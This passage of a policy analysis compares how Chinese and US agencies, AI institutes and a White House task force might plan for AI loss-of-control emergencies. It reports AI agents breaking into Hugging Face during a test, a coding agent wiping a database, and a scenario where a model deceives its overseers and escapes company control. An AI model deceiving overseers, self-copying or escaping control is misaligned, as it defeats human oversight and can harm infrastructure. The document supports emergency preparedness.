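- Recovery and reconstruction

Officials have used this sequence for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents. Zhang and colleagues suggest how it could work for AI. Developers would decide in advance which dangerous abilities should trigger which safeguards, then test their models for those abilities. Cloud providers would watch for signs of an AI copying itself. In an emergency, developers would restrict access to the model and cloud providers would cut off its access to hardware. Afterwards, investigators would look for what failed without assigning blame, and everyone involved would rehearse for the next emergency.

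AI entered China's national emergency plans in February 2025, when the National Emergency Response Plan included "artificial intelligence security" incidents among the dangers that require "mass monitoring and prevention". In April, President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should set up technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Zhang and colleagues infer that the authorities have catastrophes in mind, meaning events that cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. That threshold is close to the one Apollo Research borrowed from American homeland security practice.

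Loss of control appears in a separate document, China's AI Safety Governance Framework. A national standards committee, TC260, published the first version in September 2024 with CNCERT, the country's computer emergency response team. The September 2025 update added "prevent loss of control" as a governance principle. Companies do not have to follow the framework.

In the same month, TC260 issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services, which come closer to a contingency plan. They sort incidents, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, into ten categories and four levels of severity, and they apply the law's four phases to AI. The guidelines are for companies that provide AI services, so they mostly cover what a company should do about its own product.

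It is harder to say who would take charge if the company failed. The Cyberspace Administration of China registers public AI services and requires security assessments before release. CNCERT issues warnings, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs a vulnerability database. But Zhang and colleagues name no lead agency for a loss of control and describe no role for the Ministry of Emergency Management, which deals with earthquakes and floods.

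A small case from early 2026 suggests how these bodies behave. OpenClaw, a free AI agent that can operate a user's computer, spread rapidly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. In February the ministry warned through its database that the agent could take unauthorised actions because of misleading instructions, bad configuration or a malicious takeover. In March CNCERT warned that the agent might misunderstand its user and delete emails or important production data. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. A state-backed industry alliance told organisations to monitor for abnormal behaviour and eliminate any risk they found.

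The authorities acted quickly, but they were restricting a product that users could uninstall. They were also cyber and industry regulators, so the episode is little evidence of whether disaster officials could manage an AI emergency. China's system does give civil regulators a common set of phases, and the emergency plan gives them a reason to prepare. But Zhang and colleagues consider the country's AI emergency preparedness underdeveloped. China's AI rules have mainly dealt with harmful content and ordinary security, and the changes Zhang and colleagues propose would mostly strengthen the first two phases.

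Early warning may be the weakest part in practice, because it depends on what companies look for and disclose. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from their risk evaluations. Regulators might receive more of these results in private.

### What American agencies have been told to do

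The United States gave its homeland security officials a duty to consider catastrophes before it gave them specific instructions about AI. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022, and its main provisions are now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. The act requires the homeland security secretary and the head of FEMA to coordinate an assessment of risks that could set back or end civilisation. The act's examples include nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids, and intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies, but not AI by name.

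For a hostile AI, the planning duty is more relevant than the list. The secretary must add an annex to each of the government's interagency operational plans, with a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe. Planners have to assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are at least as badly affected, and that the armed forces are engaged in a conflict or otherwise unable to help much. FEMA must then test the strategy in a national exercise.

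These assumptions suit an attack by a fast-moving AI better than the usual assumption in disaster plans that help will arrive from outside. They are also a reason not to leave the whole job to a defence ministry, since soldiers would be busy fighting if an AI attack came during a war or had started one.

The department delivered the assessment, which the law had required by December 2023. RAND (2024) carried it out and examined AI alongside five other threats, including pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND's report does not necessarily represent the department's official view, and the law requires a new assessment only every ten years, although AI changes much faster than that.

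It is unclear whether the annex exists. Congress set no deadline for it. The deadline for the exercise starts only when the annex is complete, and the deadline for the report to Congress starts only when the exercise is complete. A department could therefore postpone all three indefinitely without missing a deadline. The act also gave the secretary no new powers except to coordinate the assessments and reports. According to *Senate Report 117-254*, an earlier, more ambitious bill would have created a committee of agencies to judge whether the government's plans for keeping itself running were adequate for each danger.

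FEMA runs a large exercise every two years, with thousands of participants from federal agencies, states and localities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2024). Legis1 reports that one of these exercises concerns a major cyber incident and is meant to test coordination, information sharing and public communication. That would also be useful practice for an AI emergency. But the government does not publish the results, so hospitals and power companies that did not take part cannot learn much from them.

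The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, to work with industry to include AI in the standards and methods of incident response teams. These would cover "fly-away kits", the portable equipment that a team takes to an incident, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The plan also encouraged CISA to add AI to its playbooks, the step-by-step instructions that federal agencies follow after a cyberattack.

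The new playbooks would require an agency's security chief to coordinate with its AI chief, its privacy officials and CAISI. Other agencies would then revise their playbooks to match, according to the R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan*. This is a modest but sensible change, because someone who sees strange traffic on a government network may not think to call an AI specialist. Little public evidence shows how far CISA and CAISI have got with either task. Even a finished playbook would cover incidents in agencies' own systems, not how a governor should respond to a water supply failure.

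In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers use to break into computers. Advanced AI models can find these flaws much faster than people can. The clearinghouse is supposed to collect and check reports, prevent duplicate work, and help distribute fixes. Companies take part voluntarily.

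The White House launched the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. At the time, Hugging Face staff still could not explain OpenAI's agents. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, describes a joint project of the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon in which government and industry engineers would rank and fix cybersecurity flaws. Gold Eagle could coordinate repairs but generally could not order them, and the administration did not say which agency would run it day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

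In August, CISA and the Treasury released software that screens vulnerability reports and removes duplicates. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, reports that pass go into VINCE, an existing system for handling vulnerabilities, so Gold Eagle supplements the old arrangements. By 3 September, the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon were jointly managing the clearinghouse, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

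Specialists doubted that the clearinghouse could do much at this scale. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), the vulnerability expert Katie Moussouris said that the centre receiving the reports lacked the money for enough analysts. She also pointed out that a single store of unrepaired flaws would attract every serious hacker. A hostile AI would have the same reason to break in. Still, she thought the clearinghouse could be valuable if officials ran it well. Others thought government could usefully tell operators which repairs were urgent.

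The Gold Eagle clearinghouse might have made the July intrusion harder if it had existed a few months earlier, because AI agents exploit many of the same flaws as human hackers. But its purpose is prevention, and the order gives it no role in stopping an AI system that is already loose.

### Whether a federal plan exists

The Future Society, a non-profit organisation that works on AI emergencies, says that no federal plan governs what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The organisation has an interest in finding such a gap, but the public documents mostly support its claim.

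The June order is the closest thing to a counterexample. Under it, officials are to create a secret test of AI models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether a model is advanced enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners. This is a federal procedure for one kind of threshold, but it is voluntary, covers only cyber abilities, and does not include steps for officials to take if the test results alarm them. The order also rules out using this part of it to create a licensing requirement.

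In practice, the White House has decided case by case. Gold reports that before Gold Eagle began, the White House banned exports of an Anthropic model, a ban it later lifted, and asked OpenAI to limit the release of one of its models. These decisions show that the government can act before a release, but they also suggest that companies could not have looked up in advance what it would do.

A system crossing a threshold in a laboratory is also different from a system attacking a power station. FEMA's disaster plans and the government's cyber incident plans would cover large parts of the response to an attack. Officials would therefore have something to work from, and The Future Society's claim is too broad if it is read as denying this. It is much stronger as a claim that no single plan connects an AI developer's alarm with containment and relief for the public. No such plan is public, although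 a secret one could exist.

The organisation adds that reporting an incident is different from responding to it. California and New York have passed laws requiring large developers to report serious incidents to state authorities. Zhang and colleagues give the deadlines as 24 hours in California when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 72 hours in New York from January 2027. The United States had no central database of AI incidents at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). A civil agency that wanted to lead would need to get the reports to its duty officers and agree in advance what those officers do next.

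### The view that cyber playbooks are enough

Some people would consider this planning unnecessary. An AI that breaks into a company uses stolen passwords and software flaws, as human hackers do. Another company has usually developed the AI, and its engineers can switch it off, as its lawyers will want. On this view, the victim should call its security team and the police and have its servers rebuilt, while the developer should stop the model.

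The events of 2026 fit this description fairly well. Hugging Face found the intruder in its logs and reported a crime, and OpenAI eventually stopped the test. The White House seems to take a similar view. Its June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws. The Action Plan also adds AI to existing playbooks and does not propose a separate emergency plan.

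There are good reasons to prefer a playbook that people have used, since security teams know it and it does not require anyone to decide whether an AI "wanted" to cause harm. Alex Stamos, a security executive, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government did not need to step in with a clearinghouse because the private sector was already doing the work. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) also supports the existing system, in which researchers report flaws directly under widely accepted rules. It warns that a state clearinghouse would give officials a view into companies' private algorithms. Both arguments concern software repairs, though, which are much easier to decentralise than an order to disconnect a region's network.

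The playbook depends on there being a responsible company that can be found in time. In July, Hugging Face had to go to the police without knowing which company was responsible. If a system were attacking hospitals, a delay of several days in identifying the company would be much more serious.

Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so there may be no company that can shut these models down. Franco notes in Small Wars Journal that companies already run Chinese open-weight models with strong hacking abilities on their own machines. If one of these copies escaped its operator's control, its Chinese developer could not shut it down. Criminal law would not help much either if nobody had intended a break-in.

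*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports borrowing from existing crisis plans but warns that AI can act faster than people can respond and that its role in an incident may be hard to prove. Both problems already exist in cyber defence, where attackers use automation and hide their identity. A hostile AI could make them worse without making existing methods useless.

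The existing cyber playbook is probably enough for incidents in Gruetzemacher's Class 0, the mildest. A government could keep using it for these incidents and specify when it stops applying. Sensible conditions would be that nobody can identify the operator within a day, the operator cannot stop the system, or essential services in more than one region have begun to fail. CISA could write these conditions now, because doing so depends more on agreement than on new technology.

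### Weaknesses of the civil agencies

Neither CISA nor FEMA is known for understanding how advanced AI models behave, which matters most when officials have to verify an alarm. The usual reply is that an emergency agency can lead a flood response while relying on outside hydrologists. It could likewise get AI advice from CAISI, as the Action Plan already proposes for the playbooks. This would work if the advisers were available immediately and the agency understood enough to ask the right questions. If the agency had never rehearsed with them, it might lose the first day of the response.

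CISA's decline is a more immediate problem. Stamos told Cybersecurity Dive that Congress had given CISA the job of spreading warnings about vulnerabilities, and that President Trump had since hollowed out the agency. The administration had also ended an important arrangement for working with companies and frozen many partnerships with infrastructure operators. The argument for civil agencies depends on those relationships. By October 2026, CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the government's latest AI security project, according to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*.

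Stamos proposes rehiring the staff and rebuilding the relationships. That would be quicker than creating a new agency, and the June order still relies on CISA to issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools. But if the government gave CISA the plan this year without restoring its staff, the agency would have too few people to carry out most of it.

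The choice of the Treasury for the clearinghouse shows that another civil department cannot easily replace CISA. The Treasury had some claim to the job because large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws. However, Moussouris said that the department had neither the mission nor the relationships to coordinate vulnerabilities. It had also suffered three major hacks in five years and lost many of its cybersecurity leaders in 2025, according to Bloomberg News' *Trio of Hacks at Treasury Exposes Pattern That Has Banks Nervous* (2025). Banks are also worried because the Treasury had promised to keep their scan results private and away from regulators, but Gold Eagle is supposed to share findings across government, according to American Banker's *The catch in Trump’s new bank cybersecurity hub*. Operators may delay reporting a strange intrusion if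 they expect their regulator to learn of it.

Civil agencies also depend on others for secret intelligence. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models count as dangerous, in consultation with several officials, including CISA's director. The 2022 act requires the US Geological Survey and NASA to take part in the assessment, but the FBI is the only intelligence body on the list of required participants in the U.S. Code. The secretary can invite others. A plan for a threat that might first appear on a foreign server would need to include the NSA from the beginning and specify how quickly it must pass warnings to people without security clearance.

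The last objection is that emergency agencies are used to arriving after the damage. China's law puts prevention and monitoring before rescue, but the American annex covers feeding and sheltering people after a catastrophe. Defenders can fairly answer that somebody has to do relief work and that the other candidates would do it badly. But a hostile AI complicates even that work. An emergency agency would normally restore electricity as fast as possible, but here it would have to keep people alive without power until specialists had checked the area's computers for copies of the AI.

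## The case for AI institutes or a new specialist unit

The argument for letting an AI institute write the plan is that institutes have expertise that is scarce in government. Specialists would have to check an area's computers for copies of an AI system. Few people in government know what to look for, and many of those few work in the institutes that test advanced models. Testers have watched models misread instructions, cheat and hide what they were doing, so they have a good chance of telling a malfunction from an attack. They also know which engineer to call at the company that built the model. And they can judge whether containment has worked, which is difficult if the model behaves well whenever it detects a test.

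Developers have found the testers useful. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described how CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute had found weaknesses in their defences against "jailbreaks", the tricks people use to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic added that the institutes had helped strengthen its security, monitoring and response procedures, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025). Testing before release also gives planners some notice of abilities that may spread. Egan and colleagues argue that cheaper, foreign or freely downloadable models reliably acquire an ability soon after the best models do.

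Testers are not the only people who can do this work, though. In July 2026, Hugging Face caught the intruders without their help. OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents, even though it knew its models better than any government did. Testers might have helped most when Hugging Face knew it had an intruder but not which model it was.

### CAISI as the lead for AI risks

In a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Egan and colleagues propose making CAISI the government's interagency lead for AI risks. CAISI would test models for dangerous abilities, using other agencies' experts and classified data, and share its findings with the rest of government. Other departments would keep their own specialists. The plan would cost $59.2 million a year, including the cost of 100 staff and $5 million for computing.

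The budget gives CAISI ten cyber experts, ten biologists, ten people to look for Chinese Communist Party influence in models and five to monitor other foreign risks. It has no line for loss of control or emergency planning, although the 20 general evaluators and AI scientists could presumably work on both.

Although the proposal calls CAISI the lead, a new working group under the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council would write the contingency plans. The group would use CAISI's test results to write "policy playbooks" that set out which legal powers the government could use against each danger and which decision makers to inform as that danger grew. CISA would keep its separate playbooks for handling incidents, with advice from CAISI and the companies, and would lead regular exercises.

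Egan and colleagues want these playbooks ready in advance because a new federal rule typically takes two to three years to make. Plans also go out of date. The government published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016 and did not substantially revise it for eight years. An institute that tests each new generation of models could at least tell planners when one of their assumptions no longer holds.

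The proposals on information are more ambitious. Companies were sharing what they knew with the federal government voluntarily, and Egan and colleagues expected them to share less as the disadvantages of openness grew. They recommend a law to protect employees who report dangers to national security, since existing whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal acts. They also want officials to draft a scheme now for compulsory reporting and testing, and to use it if the voluntary arrangements fail.

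A full-time AI Security Review Board would investigate serious incidents. It could compel companies to hand over evidence, and would offer them some protection from liability in return for cooperating. It would be modeled on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had part-time members and no power to compel evidence. That board completed only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025.

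### An emergency preparedness office

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes a new office instead. The office would forecast dangerous abilities, stay in contact with developers, write the plans, coordinate other agencies, and alert the president and national security advisers in an emergency. Its AI scientists would work with specialists in defence, risk and emergency management. The paper points out that threat modelling and preparedness planning require skills that AI scientists may lack. This is a good reason not to leave the whole plan to model testers.

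They developed the proposal by writing three scenarios and asking how the government would find out about each threat and what it could do. In one, a foreign state steals a powerful model's weights, which are the files needed to run it. In another, a company publishes a model's weights, and within months people get around the safeguards that stop the model from helping to make biological weapons.

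In the remaining scenario, a company loses control of a new model that has sped up the company's AI research about tenfold. Tests suggest that the model can deceive its overseers almost reliably and may soon be able to break out of the company's systems. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but managers refuse because they fear that a less careful competitor will catch up. Earlier versions of the model have designed most of the security around it, and after a few days or months nobody can control the new model. Some employees see the danger early but do not know whom in government to contact.

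Wasil and colleagues think the government should use the first 48 hours after a warning to halt development, secure the weights and bring AI and national security experts together. They found several obstacles to this response. Federal rules at the time required companies to report the results of safety tests, so the government might never hear of a danger that researchers noticed in their ordinary work. A junior official who did hear of it might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not understand why a model that is good at AI research threatens national security. Even officials who understood the threat would have been poorly prepared to decide what to do next.

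Most of the recommendations address one of these gaps:

- Officials would regularly interview researchers at the leading developers, perhaps every month.
- At least one government hotline would have staff who could recognise an AI emergency. CISA, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI already run lines that could take on such people.
- Government auditors would work inside the companies and attend their meetings, much as resident inspectors work at American nuclear power plants.
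- Regular drills would test whether a warning reached somebody who could act on it.

The scenarios are better evidence of the gaps than of the new office's ability to close them. No officials played them out, and Wasil and colleagues did not rerun them with the office in place. They also say the best time to intervene is before the model starts improving rapidly, so the office would be most useful for early warning.

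Events in the summer of 2026 gave some support to the idea of auditors. OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. A government auditor on site might have disagreed with that decision, if the auditor had understood the alert and had somebody to call.

Federal reporting has weakened since Wasil and colleagues called the reporting rules in President Biden's executive order a useful first step. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and state laws and voluntary reviews have filled only part of the gap.

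Congress has considered several of the same ideas. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that in September 2026 senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, and send government auditors to test their products. In the House, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require audits where AI systems help to build their successors, the danger in the loss-of-control scenario. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also describes a new House caucus that intends to act as a "rapid-response body" when AI systems malfunction. Its members would ask their contacts what had happened and advise Congress, which is useful, but an emergency office would do much more.

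### The Energy Department

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would put an AI testing programme in the Department of Energy. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Developers could not release the model unless they complied. Fines would start at $1 million a day. The programme would begin within 90 days of the bill becoming law and end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

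The bill defines loss of control very broadly. The definition covers an AI system that resists being shut down, but also one that breaks an operator's rule or works beyond its intended scope, so it would include the coding agent that wiped a company's database. Such a broad definition does little harm in a research programme, where small failures may help to predict large ones, but it would be a poor trigger for an emergency plan.

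The bill has one short provision on contingency plans, which requires the programme to develop "recommended containment protocols, contingency planning, and mitigation strategies" from its test results. The bill does not say who would carry out the recommendations, gives the department no power to shut down a system in an emergency, and sets no deadline for companies to report an incident. The bill's ban on releasing a model applies only when a developer gives outsiders access, so it would not have stopped OpenAI's tests in July.

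The sponsors probably chose the Energy Department for its nuclear weapons laboratories, though neither the bill nor their statements in FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* give a reason. Scientists with security clearances already work on secret problems there, using protected computers. That security would matter because the bill calls for classified tests, and a government collection of the most advanced models' weights would attract foreign spies. Testers who want to know whether a model can help to design a nuclear weapon also need colleagues who can recognise a correct answer. Egan and colleagues quote Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, naming the department in July 2025 as a place where government experts could build such tests.

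Congress had considered giving the department AI work before. A 2024 bill, now defunct, would have given it $2.4 billion a year for five years for an AI programme that included risk evaluation, according to AGORA's summary, *Department of Energy AI Act*. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out, so the department would have to take money from other work.

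The bill has made little progress. In June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, listed no action after the Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025. A year after the referral, Hawley chaired a hearing on "rogue AI", where he mainly argued that developers should be liable for harm. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the senators did not agree on next steps. Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

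### The institutes as they are

CAISI is a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration restructured it as CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the proposals for expanding it mostly use the name CAISI. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Egan and colleagues put the British budget at $88 million for fiscal 2026.

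No law establishes CAISI (America First Policy Institute, *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*). In June 2026, a House committee approved a bill that would establish it in law and authorise funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). CAISI gets its tasks from the administration, including through the AI Action Plan, and developers give it access to their models by agreement. The White House's June order gave the classified test of advanced models to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, which were to consult other agencies (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That decision made CAISI seem less likely to become the lead agency.

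CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and that NIST's director took over temporarily. The news of Fall's resignation came on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. There is little public evidence of what CAISI did about the attack. By August, members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its safety assessments.

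In October the White House planned to bring three of CAISI's senior officials under its own science and cyber advisers, citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told the Associated Press that the government might alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more influence and money.

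The British institute has more money but a similar legal position. Ministers set it up in 2023 without an act of Parliament, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers gave both institutes access voluntarily.

The institute's best-documented part in the summer's events was the incident in its own cyber tests. It responded much faster than OpenAI did, though its incident was smaller and the agents ran on machines the institute controlled. Testers can therefore cause the kind of emergency they would be planning for. If the institute led the national response, another body would need the power to decide when one of the institute's tests had become dangerous.

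### Acting without forces or legal powers

An AI institute cannot seize a server, disconnect a region's network or deliver water. Its supporters could reply that planners do not need to own the equipment in their plans, and that engineers were enough to stop the agents in July. But in a larger emergency, a small office in a standards agency would have to ask the Pentagon, the FBI and state governors to follow its plan, and they would have little reason to agree unless the president told them to. This is a strong objection to making an institute the lead agency, but a much weaker one to letting it write the technical parts of the plan, such as how to identify a model from its traces and how to check that no copies remain.

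A formal role for CAISI might still have helped after Anthropic released its Mythos model. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and CISA still had no access to the model weeks later, according to the think tank IFP. If CAISI had been the lead for AI risks, arranging that access would clearly have been its job.

CAISI also needs the companies' goodwill. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the office more money and support. OpenAI may just value the office's work, but an office that depends on a developer for access, and perhaps for political support, may hesitate before warning about that developer. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. The money would pay for more skilled staff, but a company could still refuse them access.

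Legal powers would solve that problem but might make developers less open with government testers. If the Senate's proposal became law, the commerce secretary could send in auditors, and CAISI's testers, who work in the same department, would be the obvious people to send. A developer that now asks them to look for weaknesses might show them less if they could report a breach. Chemical Facility Security News expects fines for withholding information to make the Energy Department's programme a regulator in practice too.

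Nuclear inspectors work inside the plants they report on, so the two roles can coexist. But it is easier for an inspector to demand a document than to make a researcher share a private worry, and the interviews that Wasil and colleagues propose depend on researchers sharing such worries. One solution would be to keep CAISI's testing voluntary and put the auditors in a separate office. The testers would pass on only signs of imminent danger, under rules that companies knew beforehand. In September, President Trump suggested that he would not sign a law setting new rules for AI, so the government may not face this choice soon.

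### The time a new body needs

A new office would have to find a director, hire staff and get them security clearances while the models continued to improve. It would also compete with AI developers for the same people. Federal pay is capped at around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute. Egan and colleagues found that the best-paid job in NIST's AI evaluation budget for fiscal 2025 paid $164,000, while OpenAI was offering evaluators up to $370,000 plus shares. Expanding CAISI would be quicker than creating a new office, but its recent turnover of directors suggests that expansion would still take time.

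Labrador's *Building AI Surge Capacity* proposes a National AI Reserve Corps, a pool of experts from inside and outside government who would receive security clearances in advance and join the response in a crisis. Contracts signed beforehand would let agencies call on outside specialists immediately. This would probably provide skilled people faster than a new agency could, and at a lower permanent cost.

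However, many of those experts would work for AI companies, which would need them in the same emergency. They would also have a conflict of interest if the system came from their own company, so the government would need enough reservists from universities and rival developers to replace them. A few permanent officials would have to maintain the list of reservists and rehearse with them. CAISI could begin that work before Congress decided whether to create a larger office.

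## The case for the centre of government

A response to a hostile AI would involve soldiers, police officers, power engineers, telecoms companies and diplomats, who answer to different ministers and would often disagree. Suppose the system had copied itself into a data centre that shared a power line with a hospital. The police might want the machines left running so they could collect evidence, and the energy department might refuse to cut the line because it would be blamed for a blackout. The armed forces might want to disable a second copy on a foreign server before diplomats had called that country's government. A president or prime minister could overrule any of these departments, which could not overrule one another.

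Supporters of the centre of government can also argue that it would judge a shutdown more fairly. Gruetzemacher's rule for escalation compares the damage an AI is doing with the damage that stronger measures would do, and most departments know only one side of that comparison. An energy minister knows what damage a blackout would do, and a security agency has some idea what the AI might do next, but the head of government has to answer to voters for both kinds of damage. Gruetzemacher also wants the most severe measures to require the highest level of political approval, so the leader would have to make the decision whoever had written the plan, possibly within hours and without having rehearsed it.

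A leader's authority is limited. An American president cannot simply command state governors or private companies, and in Britain Parliament gives most legal powers to individual ministers. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wrote in September 2025 that the UK government lacked "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" involving AI, as Whittaker notes in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. The case for the centre is also stronger for making decisions than for writing plans, because a leader can choose between options that others have prepared.

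### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a White House task force that could take on some of this work. He called it the Super Intelligence Force, after his administration's new term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The charter, as reported by the Hindustan Times, names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

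An AI institute would struggle to bring these people together. However, none of the four leaders runs an agency that restores electricity or shelters people. The Department of Homeland Security does this kind of work, and it is one of several departments the task force is supposed to coordinate with.

The White House has published few details of the charter, so most of what outsiders know comes from press reports. The task force will examine biological threats and risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that it will also review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". Officials could therefore act on the recommendations without waiting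 for Congress, but this limit would be a problem if the review found that existing powers were too weak.

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to report to the president, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the Pentagon's AI steering committee is due to report to Congress. The task force's report will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Members also agreed to commission a study from the president's science advisers. One of the study's three subjects is "model control and accountability", which is the closest the announced work comes to loss of control. Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

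The reporting system that Stan says Michael will build may be the most useful product for an emergency planner. It is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks" at AI companies. A single office for companies to call might prevent a repeat of July's confusion over who in government knew about the Hugging Face intrusion. The charter also proposes studying whether the law should require companies to report.

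Companies may still hesitate to report incidents to the task force because Ferguson, one of its vice chairs, also leads the FTC, which might penalise them for what they report. He has said that the FTC is investigating AI companies over alleged rogue-AI incidents, according to the conservative outlet Townhall (2026). The task force's leaders have warned companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". This warning may persuade companies to report incidents if they expect the government to find out anyway.

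Somebody has to act on a report, however promptly it arrives. The task force must recommend improvements to the federal response, but the published accounts of its charter do not mention a contingency plan for who would disconnect which machines. Its recommendations might lead to one later in 2027.

### Holding developers responsible

Clayton holds developers responsible when their AI systems break into websites, even if the systems act autonomously. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said on 17 October, as MeriTalk (2026) reported. He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said the government immediately told Anthropic to help the affected bodies repair their systems and to prevent a repeat.

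This is a sensible rule for deciding who pays, and it gives officials somebody to call. It suited the visa case because the government knew whose agents were involved and the agents had done little damage. Like the cyber playbooks, it would help much less if nobody could identify the developer or if anyone could download the model.

A developer that accepts full responsibility for a system may still be unable to stop it. The government would then need its own containment plan, and threatening the developer with a fine would come too late to help. Clayton may see the need for such a plan, since he wants a process for coordinating the responses of companies and federal agencies. But his public remarks have mostly been about the companies' duties.

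### An intelligence chief in charge

The civil agencies depend on others for secret intelligence, a weakness that Clayton's appointment could fix. He heads the US intelligence community and is the president's principal intelligence adviser, so he would probably learn early if a foreign government stole an American model or a copy of one appeared on servers abroad.

According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, Clayton was a corporate lawyer who helped establish his firm's cybersecurity practice, and he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2017 to 2020. As a federal prosecutor in New York, he later handled cases involving espionage and threats to critical infrastructure. He is not a career intelligence officer or an AI specialist, and he had been intelligence chief for only two months when Trump gave him the AI job. He has cited the risk-management models of the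 SEC and the Federal Reserve as examples for AI, so he may treat AI companies much as a financial regulator treats banks.

The office still has disadvantages. The director of national intelligence coordinates the agencies that collect and analyse information, but the people who would shut down a data centre or deliver water do not work for him. Intelligence agencies are also used to keeping secrets, while hospitals and power companies would need early warnings in plain language. The director could solve part of this problem by letting another official issue the public warnings, if the two had agreed beforehand what that official could reveal.

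An intelligence chief may also look first for a foreign enemy. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that falling behind in AI would increase the risks, "particularly from our adversaries". The July intrusion came from an American company's own test. Analysts who assumed a foreign state was behind a similar attack could lose days investigating the wrong suspect, and a president who believed them might threaten a country that had done nothing.

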